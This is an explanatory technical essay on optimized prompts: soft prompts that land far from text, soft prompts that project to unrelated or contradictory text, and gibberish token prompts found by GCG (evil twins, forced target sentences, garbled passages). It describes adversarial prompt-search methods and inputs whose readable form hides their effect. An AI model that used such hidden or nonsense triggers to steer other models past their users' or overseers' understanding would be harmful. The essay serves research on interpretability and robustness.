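In one run Badger started from a mixture of 99.9% of the target's own embeddings and 0.1% noise. After 1,000 steps the search met the standard, but it printed "interstitial Skydragon a behaviゼウス." The starting vectors were so close to "This is a prompt sentence." that the steps must have moved them away from it. The loss function, a sum of absolute differences, is a likely reason. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the differences shrink, so a search that is nearly at the answer can keep overshooting it. For example, gradient descent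 on $|x|$ with a step of 0.1 moves from 0.001 to −0.099 and then back.

### Do the printed words have the same effect?

In Badger's experiments with GPT-2 models, the inputs that matched the target output were vectors, and the printed words are only the tokens that scored highest against those vectors. Badger concludes that the models are "unable to distinguish" English sentences from gibberish. Supporting this conclusion would require feeding the printed words back into the trained network and getting the same output.

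Badger doesn't report that test for words recovered from a trained model. He recovered strings such as "this adolesc a prompt sentence." from a small separate network, and reports that GPT-2 predicts the same next token after them as after "This is a prompt sentence." But these strings all end in "sentence.", and many different texts share a most likely next token.

Other results show that GPT-2's internal states do separate gibberish from English. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, used the same kind of information as Badger's search and recovered prompts exactly, even when they were made of random tokens. Unlike Badger's method, it checks each candidate token against the observed state before accepting it.

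Badger ran a more direct comparison in *Language Model Features*, searching for the one-token input that makes a chosen number in a GPT-2 layer as large as possible. He tried all 50,257 possible tokens, which took about two seconds. For the first number in the first block, the best token was " Pwr", while gradient descent followed by projection gave "for", which produced a smaller value.

A language model's probabilities are also evidence that it can distinguish gibberish from natural text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of natural text and of soft prompts projected to tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The paper reports values of 2.5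 to 2.8 for natural text and 5.6 to 6.2 for projected soft prompts. These are probably logarithms of perplexity, because a perplexity of 2.8 would be implausibly low for GPT-2 XL on ordinary text. If so, the perplexities are about 12 to 17 for natural text and 280 to 480 for the projections, which means that GPT-2 XL assigns the gibberish a much lower probability per token than English.

Patel and colleagues also state that replacing a soft prompt with its projected tokens loses the whole gain in performance. Their own experiment illustrates this poorly, because there may have been little gain to lose. They trained soft prompts for T5-small, an older Google model, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Accuracy was 38% without a prompt and 62% with the best soft prompt. About 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so the soft prompt may simply have switched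 the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes".

The vectors from Badger's searches do keep a weak trace of the original words. In *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, he repeated the projection for a single trained block but allowed only the five tokens of "The sky is blue." as candidates. This recovered the sentence in the right order, which random choice would have a 1 in 3,125 chance of doing. With some tuning, this worked for four blocks, but rarely for all 12. When Badger instead allowed the words of "The sky is blue or red depending on the time of day.", the trained block gave "day or day blue or" after 20,000 steps, while an untrained block recovered the target after 200.

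### Why the search ends far from text

In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is far from every token. If GPT-2's 50,257 embeddings pointed in random directions, the one best aligned with a given random vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If all the vectors had the same length, that token would be about 1.3 times that length from the random vector, which is further away than the origin. Trained embeddings aren't random, but the calculation shows how much empty space surrounds them.

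Gradient descent on the output error doesn't necessarily move the input close to a token. Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and outputs $x + y$. A token lies at (1, 1), and we want an output of 3. Every point on the line $x + y = 3$ is a solution, and the one closest to the token is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 0.7. If the search starts at (4, 0), it ends at (3.5, −0.5), which is 2.9 from the token, because the gradient changes $x$ and $y$ by equal amounts. The difference $x - y$ stays at 4 because it has no effect on the output.

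A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 has 7,680 input dimensions, and small changes along at least 6,912 independent directions leave the last-token state unchanged to first order. Gradient descent does little to remove random noise in the starting vectors that lies along these directions. The directions rotate as the input changes, so the noise isn't preserved exactly, as it would be in a linear model.

Badger matched the states at all positions, where input and output have equally many numbers and there may be no direction that leaves the output exactly unchanged. Some directions still matter far less than others. Suppose that a network turns $(x, y)$ into $(10x, 0.1y)$ and the correct input is (0, 0). With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies the errors in $x$ and $y$ by these factors:

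$$1 - 0.01 \times 10^2 = 0, \qquad 1 - 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9999$$

If the search starts at (1, 1), the first step removes the error in $x$, but 90% of the error in $y$ remains after 1,000 steps. The search still meets Badger's standard after one step, because its output error is then 0.1, while shifting both inputs by 0.05 changes the outputs by 0.5 and 0.005, a total of 0.505. At that point $y$ is still wrong by 1, which is 20 times the shift.

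This would explain why training makes the recovered text worse. Badger finds that the trained GPT-2 is much more poorly conditioned than the untrained one, so a successful search can leave more of the starting noise in place. The scoring formula may add to the problem, because its inverse matrix magnifies some kinds of noise before a token is chosen.

Another possible explanation is that training damages the embedding table. Badger tested this by putting an untrained table into the trained model, and the recovered text didn't improve. This result doesn't rule the explanation out, because he used a version of the search that adjusts scores for all 50,257 tokens instead of embeddings, and that version had failed even on an untrained GPT-2 XL.

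### What training leaves unconstrained

Training also doesn't directly teach a transformer to give sensible outputs away from token embeddings. Every input vector during training is a token embedding plus a position vector, so the loss never measures the output for anything in between. Patel and colleagues suggest that the network's response there may be "highly jagged and unruly", although Badger's noise test indicates that it is fairly smooth close to real embeddings.

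A theorem about much simpler networks shows how this can happen. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

The sign of $N(x)$ gives the predicted class, and training changes only the $w_i$. The gradient of $N$ with respect to $w_i$ is $u_i x$ if neuron $i$ is active and zero otherwise, so each training step changes $w_i$ by a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the training inputs have the form $(x_1, x_2, 0)$, the third entry of every $w_i$ keeps its random initial value. The third input number still affects the output through these random weights, even though it was always zero in training.

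In general, let the inputs have $d$ dimensions and let the data leave $\ell$ of them unused. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at a point in the data's subspace, then with high probability the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the neurons active and half the dimensions unused, the bound is about 0.35. It doesn't shrink as the number of dimensions grows, while a typical data point gets longer. A change in the unused directions can therefore be small compared with the data point and still have a large effect on the output.

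A second theorem in the paper constructs such a change and proves that it flips the predicted class. The same direction works for many inputs. However, the theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which limits a network with 768 input numbers to three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, can make the network more robust.

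The theorems don't apply to GPT-2. Its token embeddings appear to span all 768 dimensions, so no direction is entirely absent from training. A weaker point still applies, which is that a network can fit its training inputs well while its response to other inputs depends on details that the training loss didn't measure.

### Measured distances

Most published measurements find that soft prompts end up away from text. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) find that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language. They warn that reading a soft prompt like an ordinary prompt may therefore be misleading.

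*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a soft prompt trained to make a model's answers concise. Its nearest tokens were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became", all with cosine similarities of about 0.09. This is roughly what chance would give. If 150,000 token vectors of 3,000 numbers each pointed in random directions, the one best aligned with another random vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. "London" therefore probably ranked first by chance.

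Some optimised vectors lie closer to text. In *Language Model Features*, Badger discusses an earlier worry that such vectors have too little cosine similarity to real words. He searched for inputs that strongly activate single numbers in Llama-7B, and one vector decoded to "calling". That vector was apparently much closer to the embedding of "calling", by cosine similarity, than the embedding of "called" is.

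Patel and colleagues propose a standard measure, the average squared distance from each of a soft prompt's $L$ vectors $p_i$ to the nearest token embedding:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\min_j \lVert E_j - p_i\rVert^2$$

They add two other measures, which compare the logits that the soft prompt and its projection produce and how well the model does the task with each. The three measures need not agree, because a vector can be close to a token in distance while the network responds very differently to the two.

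### Is there a natural-language manifold?

Researchers sometimes describe distance from text as distance from a manifold. For instance, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* refers to keeping a model's activations on "the natural language manifold". A manifold is a space that looks flat at a small enough scale and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, such as the surface of a sphere. Token embeddings are isolated points, so they could at most be a sample from a manifold. If they were, researchers could measure how far a soft prompt is from that manifold instead of from the nearest token.

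Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, test this idea by counting how many tokens lie within a given radius of a chosen token. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 4 if the points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, and by 8 if they are spread evenly through a solid block. In $D$ dimensions the factor is $2^D$, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius gives a straight line with slope $D$. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold with low curvature.

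They also test a looser structure, called a fibre bundle. A long rope, for example, looks three-dimensional at a radius smaller than its thickness and like a line at a larger radius. The slope can therefore fall as the radius grows, but it cannot rise. A significant rise is evidence against both structures.

For the token "#" in GPT-2, the estimated dimension is about 53. If the dimension were the same at every radius, increasing the radius by only 23% would take the number of tokens within it from one to the whole vocabulary, so most tokens would be at nearly the same distance from "#". Around "$", the dimension changes at radii of about 3.8 and 4.0. Badger's searches start much further out, from vectors with a length of about 14. The noise in his stopping rule moves each token's vector by only about 1.4.

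Robinson and colleagues tested the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B at a significance level of 0.001. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at some tokens in all four models, and it also rejected the fibre bundle hypothesis at some tokens in every model except Pythia. In GPT-2 these tokens can only appear at the beginning of a word, and in Pythia nearly all of them are word fragments.

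A surface with strong enough curvature could produce the same counts, so a rejection doesn't prove that no smooth surface fits. A failure to reject isn't evidence for a manifold either. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to get less stable responses, but this can't be established from the distances between embeddings alone.

They also argue that a longer context can't permanently remove the irregularities. Their argument uses a lemma that if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are manifolds, $Y$ must be one. The lemma is false for general spaces (Bing's dogbone space isn't a manifold, but its product with a line is), though it holds for smooth surfaces.

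The tests examine embeddings before the network processes them, while "natural-language manifold" refers to activations inside the network. The tests therefore don't rule out such a manifold, but they make it risky to assume a smooth surface at either level. Researchers don't need that assumption to measure a vector's length or to compare its distance from the nearest token with the distances between tokens. They can also compare the internal states produced by a soft prompt with those produced by a large sample of real text.

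### Effective soft prompts close to the wrong text

The search can also stay near text if we ask it to. In the example with output $x + y$, we can add a penalty for distance from the token at (1, 1):

$$(x+y-3)^2 + \gamma\left((x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, the best point is about (1.4975, 1.4975). Its output is 2.995, very close to the target of 3, and its distance from the token is 0.70 instead of 2.9. A search from (4, 0) now reaches this point too, because the penalty gradually removes the difference between $x$ and $y$. A larger penalty brings the best point closer to the token but moves the output further from the target. With $\gamma = 2$, the best point is (1.25, 1.25), where the output is only 2.5.

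Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Waywardness*, applied such a penalty to soft prompts. They wanted to know whether a soft prompt can do one task well while projecting to a text that describes another. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. For each task they trained soft prompts towards 62 unrelated texts, of which 32 were descriptions of other tasks and 30 were random sentences from The Pile. The loss was

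$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task, $E(t)$ holds the embeddings of the unrelated text $t$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. Every search began at $E(t)$ and ran for 2,000 steps. For comparison, Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts of the same length from the same starting points with no penalty. The table gives averages over all 62 texts and three runs with different random seeds, with $\gamma = 0.01$. The last column is an F1 score, which measures how many words the projected text shares with the intended one.

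| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer that a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

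An overlap of 94% generally means a single wrong word. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy while projecting exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another graded film reviews about as well as usual while projecting to a line of C++ code. The text can even contradict the task, which Khashabi and colleagues illustrate with a soft prompt that classifies sentiment but projects to an instruction to reverse it.

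Imperfect projections sometimes contain traces of the task. For the five-grade review task, several contain the word "terrible", as in "terrible sheep" instead of the intended "passive sheep". A reader might guess from this that the prompt has something to do with reviews, but the exact projections contain no such clue.

With prompts of only four tokens, the overlap fell below 60%. At 14 tokens or more it was close to 100% with little loss of accuracy, presumably because more vectors give the search more directions in which to change the output. Larger models also lost less accuracy. On SST-2, the penalty reduced accuracy by 1.2% in GPT-2 small and by 0.2% in GPT-2 XL, relative to the accuracy without it.

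Khashabi and colleagues explain these results by pointing out that a whole region of vectors projects to each token, and a deep network can respond very differently to different points in that region. Under their dot-product rule, multiplying a vector by any positive number doesn't change which token it projects to, so each region extends outward without limit. Therefore, although the penalty pulls the vectors towards the text, even a perfect overlap score doesn't show that they are close to it.

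In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) directly tested how close such inputs can lie to ordinary words in models that combine text with images. They optimised 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts, starting each from the embedding of an ordinary word. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from text, OWL-v2, which finds objects in images, and an image classifier. They plotted performance at distances of 0.1 to 1.0 from the starting word. Close to words unrelated to a concept, they found vectors that made the models generate, detect or classify that concept. One vector whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Starting from related words gave no clear advantage.

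The search settings partly explain why these vectors stayed so close. Trabucco and colleagues ran the Adam optimiser for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam usually changes each entry of a vector by at most about the learning rate per step, so each entry could move by only about 0.1 in total. In both studies, the final position depended heavily on the starting point, which was a word for Trabucco and colleagues and noise for Badger.

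A search that starts in noise and has no penalty for distance from text therefore typically ends far from text, but a soft prompt doesn't need to be far from text to work. The evidence for this in language models comes from tasks with two to six possible answers. Staying close to text may reduce performance more when the model has to produce a long exact passage, since that takes much more of a vector's capacity.

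We can learn little about a soft prompt from its projection, even when the projection describes the task correctly. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts to project to those instead of to unrelated texts. Accuracy fell by 1.6% on average relative to prompts trained without a projection penalty, compared with 1.4% for the unrelated texts.

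## Nonsense prompts made of real tokens

A continuous input may lose its effect when its vectors are replaced with nearby tokens. Searching only over real tokens avoids this problem, because every candidate is already text. This search is harder, but it still finds gibberish prompts that produce a chosen output.

Two prompts can have the same greedy completion or nearly the same output distribution, even though different texts almost surely give different distributions. GPT-2 has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens but only about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, so the average ten-token text is the greedy completion of about $10^{47}$ prompts. Hardly any of these prompts can be readable, because even if English allowed 20 plausible choices for each token, there would be only about $10^{26}$ readable 20-token prompts. Since $10^{47}$ is only an average, some texts may have no prompt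 that produces them.

### Choosing tokens with gradients

Gradient descent can move a vector by a small step in any direction, but a token can only give way to another token, whose embedding may be far away. Running the network on every possible replacement at every position takes too long for most models. Gradients reduce the work by estimating which replacements are worth trying. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at one position, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ there changes the loss by approximately

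$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (E_b - E_a)$$

One gradient therefore ranks the whole vocabulary, at the cost of one dot product per token.

The estimate is reliable only over short distances. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0 and the loss is $(x-1)^2$, so the gradient is −2. For tokens at 0.9 and 3, the estimated changes in loss are −1.8 and −6, which makes the token at 3 look better. But the loss falls from 1 to 0.01 at the first token and rises to 4 at the second. The search therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist of replacements. It runs the network on some of those candidates, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats.

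In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) trace this approach to HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers. Like most of the studies below, they use a 2023 version called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. (They are a different group from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, who proved the theorems about ReLU networks.)

### Evil twins

An evil twin of a prompt $p^*$ is a prompt $p$ that people can't understand but that gives nearly the same distribution over continuations. Melamed and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

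$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\Vert\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a whole continuation that the model generates after $p^*$, and $P(d \mid p)$ is the product of its next-token probabilities after $p$. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that the only possible continuations are "yes" and "no", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after the original prompt. If a candidate gives each a probability of 0.5, the divergence is

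$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

A candidate with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21 has a divergence of only 0.0003. Swapping the first candidate and the original changes the divergence from 0.193 to 0.223, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

Real continuations are too numerous to add up, so Melamed and colleagues sample $n$ of them from the original prompt and look for the prompt that makes the sample most likely:

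$$p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

The terms $\log P(d_i \mid p^*)$ don't depend on $p$, so they can be left out. In the example, a sample of 80 "yes" and 20 "no" is most likely under a prompt that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. If the sample contained 84 "yes", the best probability would be 0.84, so a small sample can make the search slightly inaccurate.

The main experiment used 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, and 100 sampled replies to each from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. As a baseline, GPT-4 generated a candidate prompt from the replies. GCG started from either arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or GPT-4's candidate (a warm start). For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4's candidate, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The twin, "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", had a divergence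 of 4.4.

If these figures use natural logarithms, a typical reply to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the twin and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. In a 100-token reply, the twin's divergence of 4.4 would make each token about 4% less probable on average.

The warm-start twin had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess for 92% of prompts, and the cold-start twin did for 54%. GPT-4's guess is a fairly weak baseline, because GPT-4 had to infer the prompt from the replies, and any change in style or emphasis caused by its wording raises the divergence. The search also failed on some prompts. For "I started eating healthier.", the divergence stayed at about 24 from either starting point.

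Melamed and colleagues also ran the search with soft prompts and found that restricting it to real tokens makes it much harder. For one prompt in Pythia-1.4B, the soft prompt's divergence approached zero as they used more sampled continuations. Cold-start token prompts for the same model had an average divergence of 18.2 across 100 sentences.

The twins don't depend on their strange characters. Cutting the 32,000-token vocabulary by about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in English text left the twins about as close as before. Penalising improbable wording made them more readable but less close, and the ordinary warm-start twin was closer than the penalised one in 70% of comparisons.

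### Twins on other models

A prompt that works on several models is less likely to depend on peculiarities of one model's weights. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 warm-start twins to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself, and asked GPT-4 whether each reply answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B's replies got the top rating for 71 twins, Gemini Pro's for 75, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36.

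Oddly, twins made for Vicuna-7B worked slightly better on Gemini Pro, probably because many of them keep words from GPT-4's guess, such as "stars", and a capable model can work out a question from a few such words. The rating is also a looser test than the divergence, since a reply can answer the question without resembling Vicuna's replies.

Cold-start twins provide a stricter test because their search didn't begin with readable text. Melamed and colleagues found them on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, transfer between the largest and smallest models was partial in both directions and only slightly better towards the smaller one. Twins found on the largest model had a divergence of 18.0 on the smallest, 35% above the 13.3 of the smallest model's own twins. In the other direction the figure was 28.5, or 44% above the largest model's own 19.7. Divergences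 are generally lower on the small model, whichever model the twins come from, so the raw figures exaggerate the difference in transfer. These averages only weakly support the paper's conclusion that twins from large models transfer very well to small ones but not the reverse.

### Making a model write one particular sentence

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for nonsense prompts that make a chat model's greedy completion contain one chosen sentence, whereas an evil twin has to reproduce a whole distribution of replies. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and each search started from a row of exclamation marks. The harmless targets were opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, and first sentences of corporate emails, 200 of each. The table gives the share of searches that succeeded.

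| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Short targets were much easier. The success rate for texts of up to ten tokens was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B, but it fell below 20% and 10%, respectively, for texts of more than 22 tokens. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly affects the first few tokens, since each later token also depends on the text already generated. Success would fall with length anyway, because every token has to match. If each token independently had a 95% chance of being right, ten tokens would all be right 60% of the time and 22 tokens only 32% of the time. Lengthening the prompt from 20 tokens to 30 raised Llama-2-7B's success on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

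Success also depended on how predictable the target was. The kinds of text with the lowest average perplexity had the highest success rates, although there was no clear trend among individual texts. Success was below 3% for targets made of random tokens. This fits with Fort's result for tokens, which implies that a 20-token prompt would control only two or three random tokens. A natural sentence is easier because the model can produce most of it once the prompt has established the subject and style.

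For example, in one failed search, the target sentence described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna-7B also called it the second and final studio album, but attributed it to the Russian post-hardcore band Glintshake. The nonsense prompt contained "Mosk", "Russian", "Studio" and "zweiten", a form of the German word for "second", but nothing that identified the band.

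Cherepanova and Zou also compared nonsense prompts with a natural one that asked the model to repeat the target sentence. They measured the average negative log-probability of the target's tokens. On Llama-2-7B and Wikipedia sentences, it was 0.60 after the nonsense prompts and 1.9 after the natural ones, or typical token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.15. On Vicuna-7B the natural prompts did better, with 0.09 against 0.26 for the nonsense prompts. The difference between the models may partly reflect how they begin a reply, since a chat model that starts with a polite preface scores poorly on this measure even if it then repeats the sentence perfectly.

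When Cherepanova and Zou reduced Llama-2-7B's final-layer states for the last token to two dimensions, successful nonsense prompts, natural prompts and strings of random tokens formed separate clusters. So the model doesn't process a successful nonsense prompt like a random string. The gap between the nonsense and natural prompts is harder to interpret, because every natural prompt opened with the same instruction, and that shared wording could produce a cluster by itself.

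### How easily they break

Most nonsense prompts stop working after a small change. Removing or replacing a single token at random broke more than 70% of Cherepanova and Zou's successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing all the punctuation broke 97%, but this usually deletes several tokens at once, so the result doesn't prove that punctuation has a special role.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested whether tokens could be deleted from nonsense prompts without changing the completion. They took unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, recorded Pythia-6.9B's greedy completions, and found 208 ten-token nonsense prompts that produced exactly the same completions. They repeated the main tests on five other models. They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the completion stayed the same. They could delete at least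 one token from 73% of the prompts, and about 20% of the tokens overall. Deleting a random token should therefore change the completion for roughly 80% of prompts, which is close to Cherepanova and Zou's figure.

The dispensable tokens were often digits, punctuation or fragments of code. GCG keeps the prompt length fixed, so it has to fill every position even when fewer tokens would do. The last token was almost never dispensable or replaceable, and it usually formed an ordinary word pair with the first token of the completion. In Pythia's training data, pairs at this boundary were about as common as pairs in natural text, whereas most pairs inside the nonsense prompts never occurred.

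Changing the order of the tokens was just as damaging. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared the completions before and after shuffling using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Shuffling all the tokens gave a score of 0.03, and shuffling all but the last gave 0.06. Melamed and colleagues found that the original prompts were more sensitive to order than their twins in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, but less sensitive in Mistral. They report no significant difference for Vicuna, though their confidence interval for warm-start twins suggests that these were somewhat more sensitive than the originals.

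Natural prompts were fragile in similar ways. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia prompts without changing the completion, often leaving ungrammatical text. Shuffling the remaining tokens gave a BLEU score of 0.02. Removing the words that the completion doesn't depend on can therefore turn a natural prompt into gibberish.

### Is the gibberish meaningless?

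A nonsense prompt could be an accidental trigger, whose tokens push the network's internal states into the right region through effects unrelated to their meaning in ordinary text. Or it could carry a compressed or distorted version of a meaningful request, which the model recovers much as a person reads a telegram.

The words in the twins are evidence that they keep some of the original prompt's meaning in distorted form. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the twin was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". "Két" is Hungarian for "two", a word that GPT-4's guess lacked, so the search seems to have recovered it from the replies. Cold-start twins also contain related words, which can't have come from a readable starting text because the search had none. The one for "How can cities become more eco-friendly?" includes "ways", "city" and "clean".

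Cherepanova and Zou found something similar for single sentences. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", which never appeared in the targets but indicate the kind of text required. On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target, and prompts with more target tokens weren't significantly more successful.

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested meaning more directly by replacing each token with each of 10,000 common ones. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the completion unchanged. Some were fillers that could not be deleted but could be replaced with any of hundreds of unrelated tokens. Others were keywords with a few related substitutes, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the completion from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

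That example is more orderly than average. Among replacements that changed a single word of the completion, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token. Meaning therefore tends to carry over, but only weakly.

Keywords don't fully explain why the twins work. Melamed and colleagues expected only a few words in each twin to matter, and tested this by replacing single tokens with a marker for unknown text. This altered the twins' effects more than the original prompts', and in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 almost every token had some effect. The result fits better with the twins being accidental triggers, or at least with their filler tokens having effects unrelated to their ordinary meaning.

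Gibberish prompts also arise when words are not split into pieces. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens. The twin of a sentence about Tom playing in the grass began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and contained "Tom" further on. Its most influential token was the final full stop. Removing it changed the output distribution by a divergence of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for the next most influential token, "Bee". The full stop was also the most influential token in the original sentence, with a divergence of 14.8. A full stop is evidence that a new sentence comes next, but it carries no information about Tom.

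### Answering questions from garbled text

If nonsense prompts carry meaning, a model should be able to use that meaning for a new purpose. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* by garbling short passages and asking ordinary questions about them. To garble a passage, they shuffled its words, inserted exclamation marks, and then searched for token changes that made two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, more likely to translate the string back into the original.

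One passage was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its garbled version starts with "Each and : algebra dinner!" and later includes "7", "seastar", "collected", "5", "14" and "starfish" among fragments of code and German. Duan and colleagues used 100 facts about invented people and companies, which no model could have learned beforehand, and 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models not used in the search. The shuffled passages are the search's starting points.

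| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: garbled | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The comparison with shuffled text is the strongest evidence that nonsense can carry meaning. Shuffled passages contain all the original words but don't show which number belongs to which object. The garbled versions did better than the shuffled ones on every model, so the search must have restored some of those relations in a form that other models could use. An accidental trigger in Mistral-7B or Vicuna-7B would be unlikely to help GPT-4o with arithmetic.

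Another baseline kept only the most influential tokens of each passage. With 70% of the tokens, Llama-3-70B answered 24% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 75% for the garbled versions. This comparison is less convincing because, in the example that Duan and colleagues print, the shortened passage is missing the number 14, which is needed to work out the total number of arms.

The meaning also depends heavily on the original words, since the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues started the search without them and barred it from using them. Their method therefore shows that models can recover the meaning of a badly damaged sentence, which is a weaker claim than that models share their own language. Models can also only partly interpret the damaged text by itself. The internal states for a garbled passage became much more similar to those for the original once the model had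 also processed the question, which suggests that the question helped it interpret the words.

Duan and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 instructions with their answers, using either the original instructions or garbled versions. The two kinds of training worked about equally well, as a judge model chose the replies of the models trained on garbled instructions about half the time. This is partly because the answers were readable in both cases. On a broader test, Llama-3-70B scored 76% after training on the original instructions, 75% on garbled ones and 63% on random tokens. Llama-3-8B scored 56%, 55% and 50%, so garbled instructions had a smaller advantage over random tokens in that model.

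### Different processing, similar output

Evidence from inside the network gives some support to the accidental-trigger reading. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared machine-generated and human prompts that led to similar outputs. The two kinds produced different attention patterns and activated different units. They tentatively conclude that only human prompts engage a "genuinely linguistic circuit".

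Melamed, McCabe and Huang reached a more mixed result. They trained simple classifiers to separate twins from the original prompts using a few numbers from the last token's internal state, and these were highly accurate. They then set the most distinctive numbers to zero. If the twins worked through a separate mechanism that relied on those numbers, this should have damaged their predictions more than those for the original prompts. In most layers the damage was about the same. (Their classifiers also did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the separate clusters that Cherepanova and Zou found.)

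Different internal states are weak evidence against meaning, since a sentence and its translation also produce different states. The two readings probably apply to different tokens within the same prompt. Keywords and the last token contribute roughly what they would in ordinary text, while many fillers seem to work through side effects specific to one model. Prompts whose search started from real words contain more recoverable meaning, which would explain why they transfer best.

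### Newer models

The newest models that Duan and colleagues tested date from 2024. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, studied a related effect in newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B. Their prompts are readable instructions about tone, ritual or persona that avoid any vocabulary from the task. A language model proposed the prompts, a word filter rejected any that mentioned the task, and the search kept those that gave the most correct answers. The search used only the target model's outputs, not its gradients.

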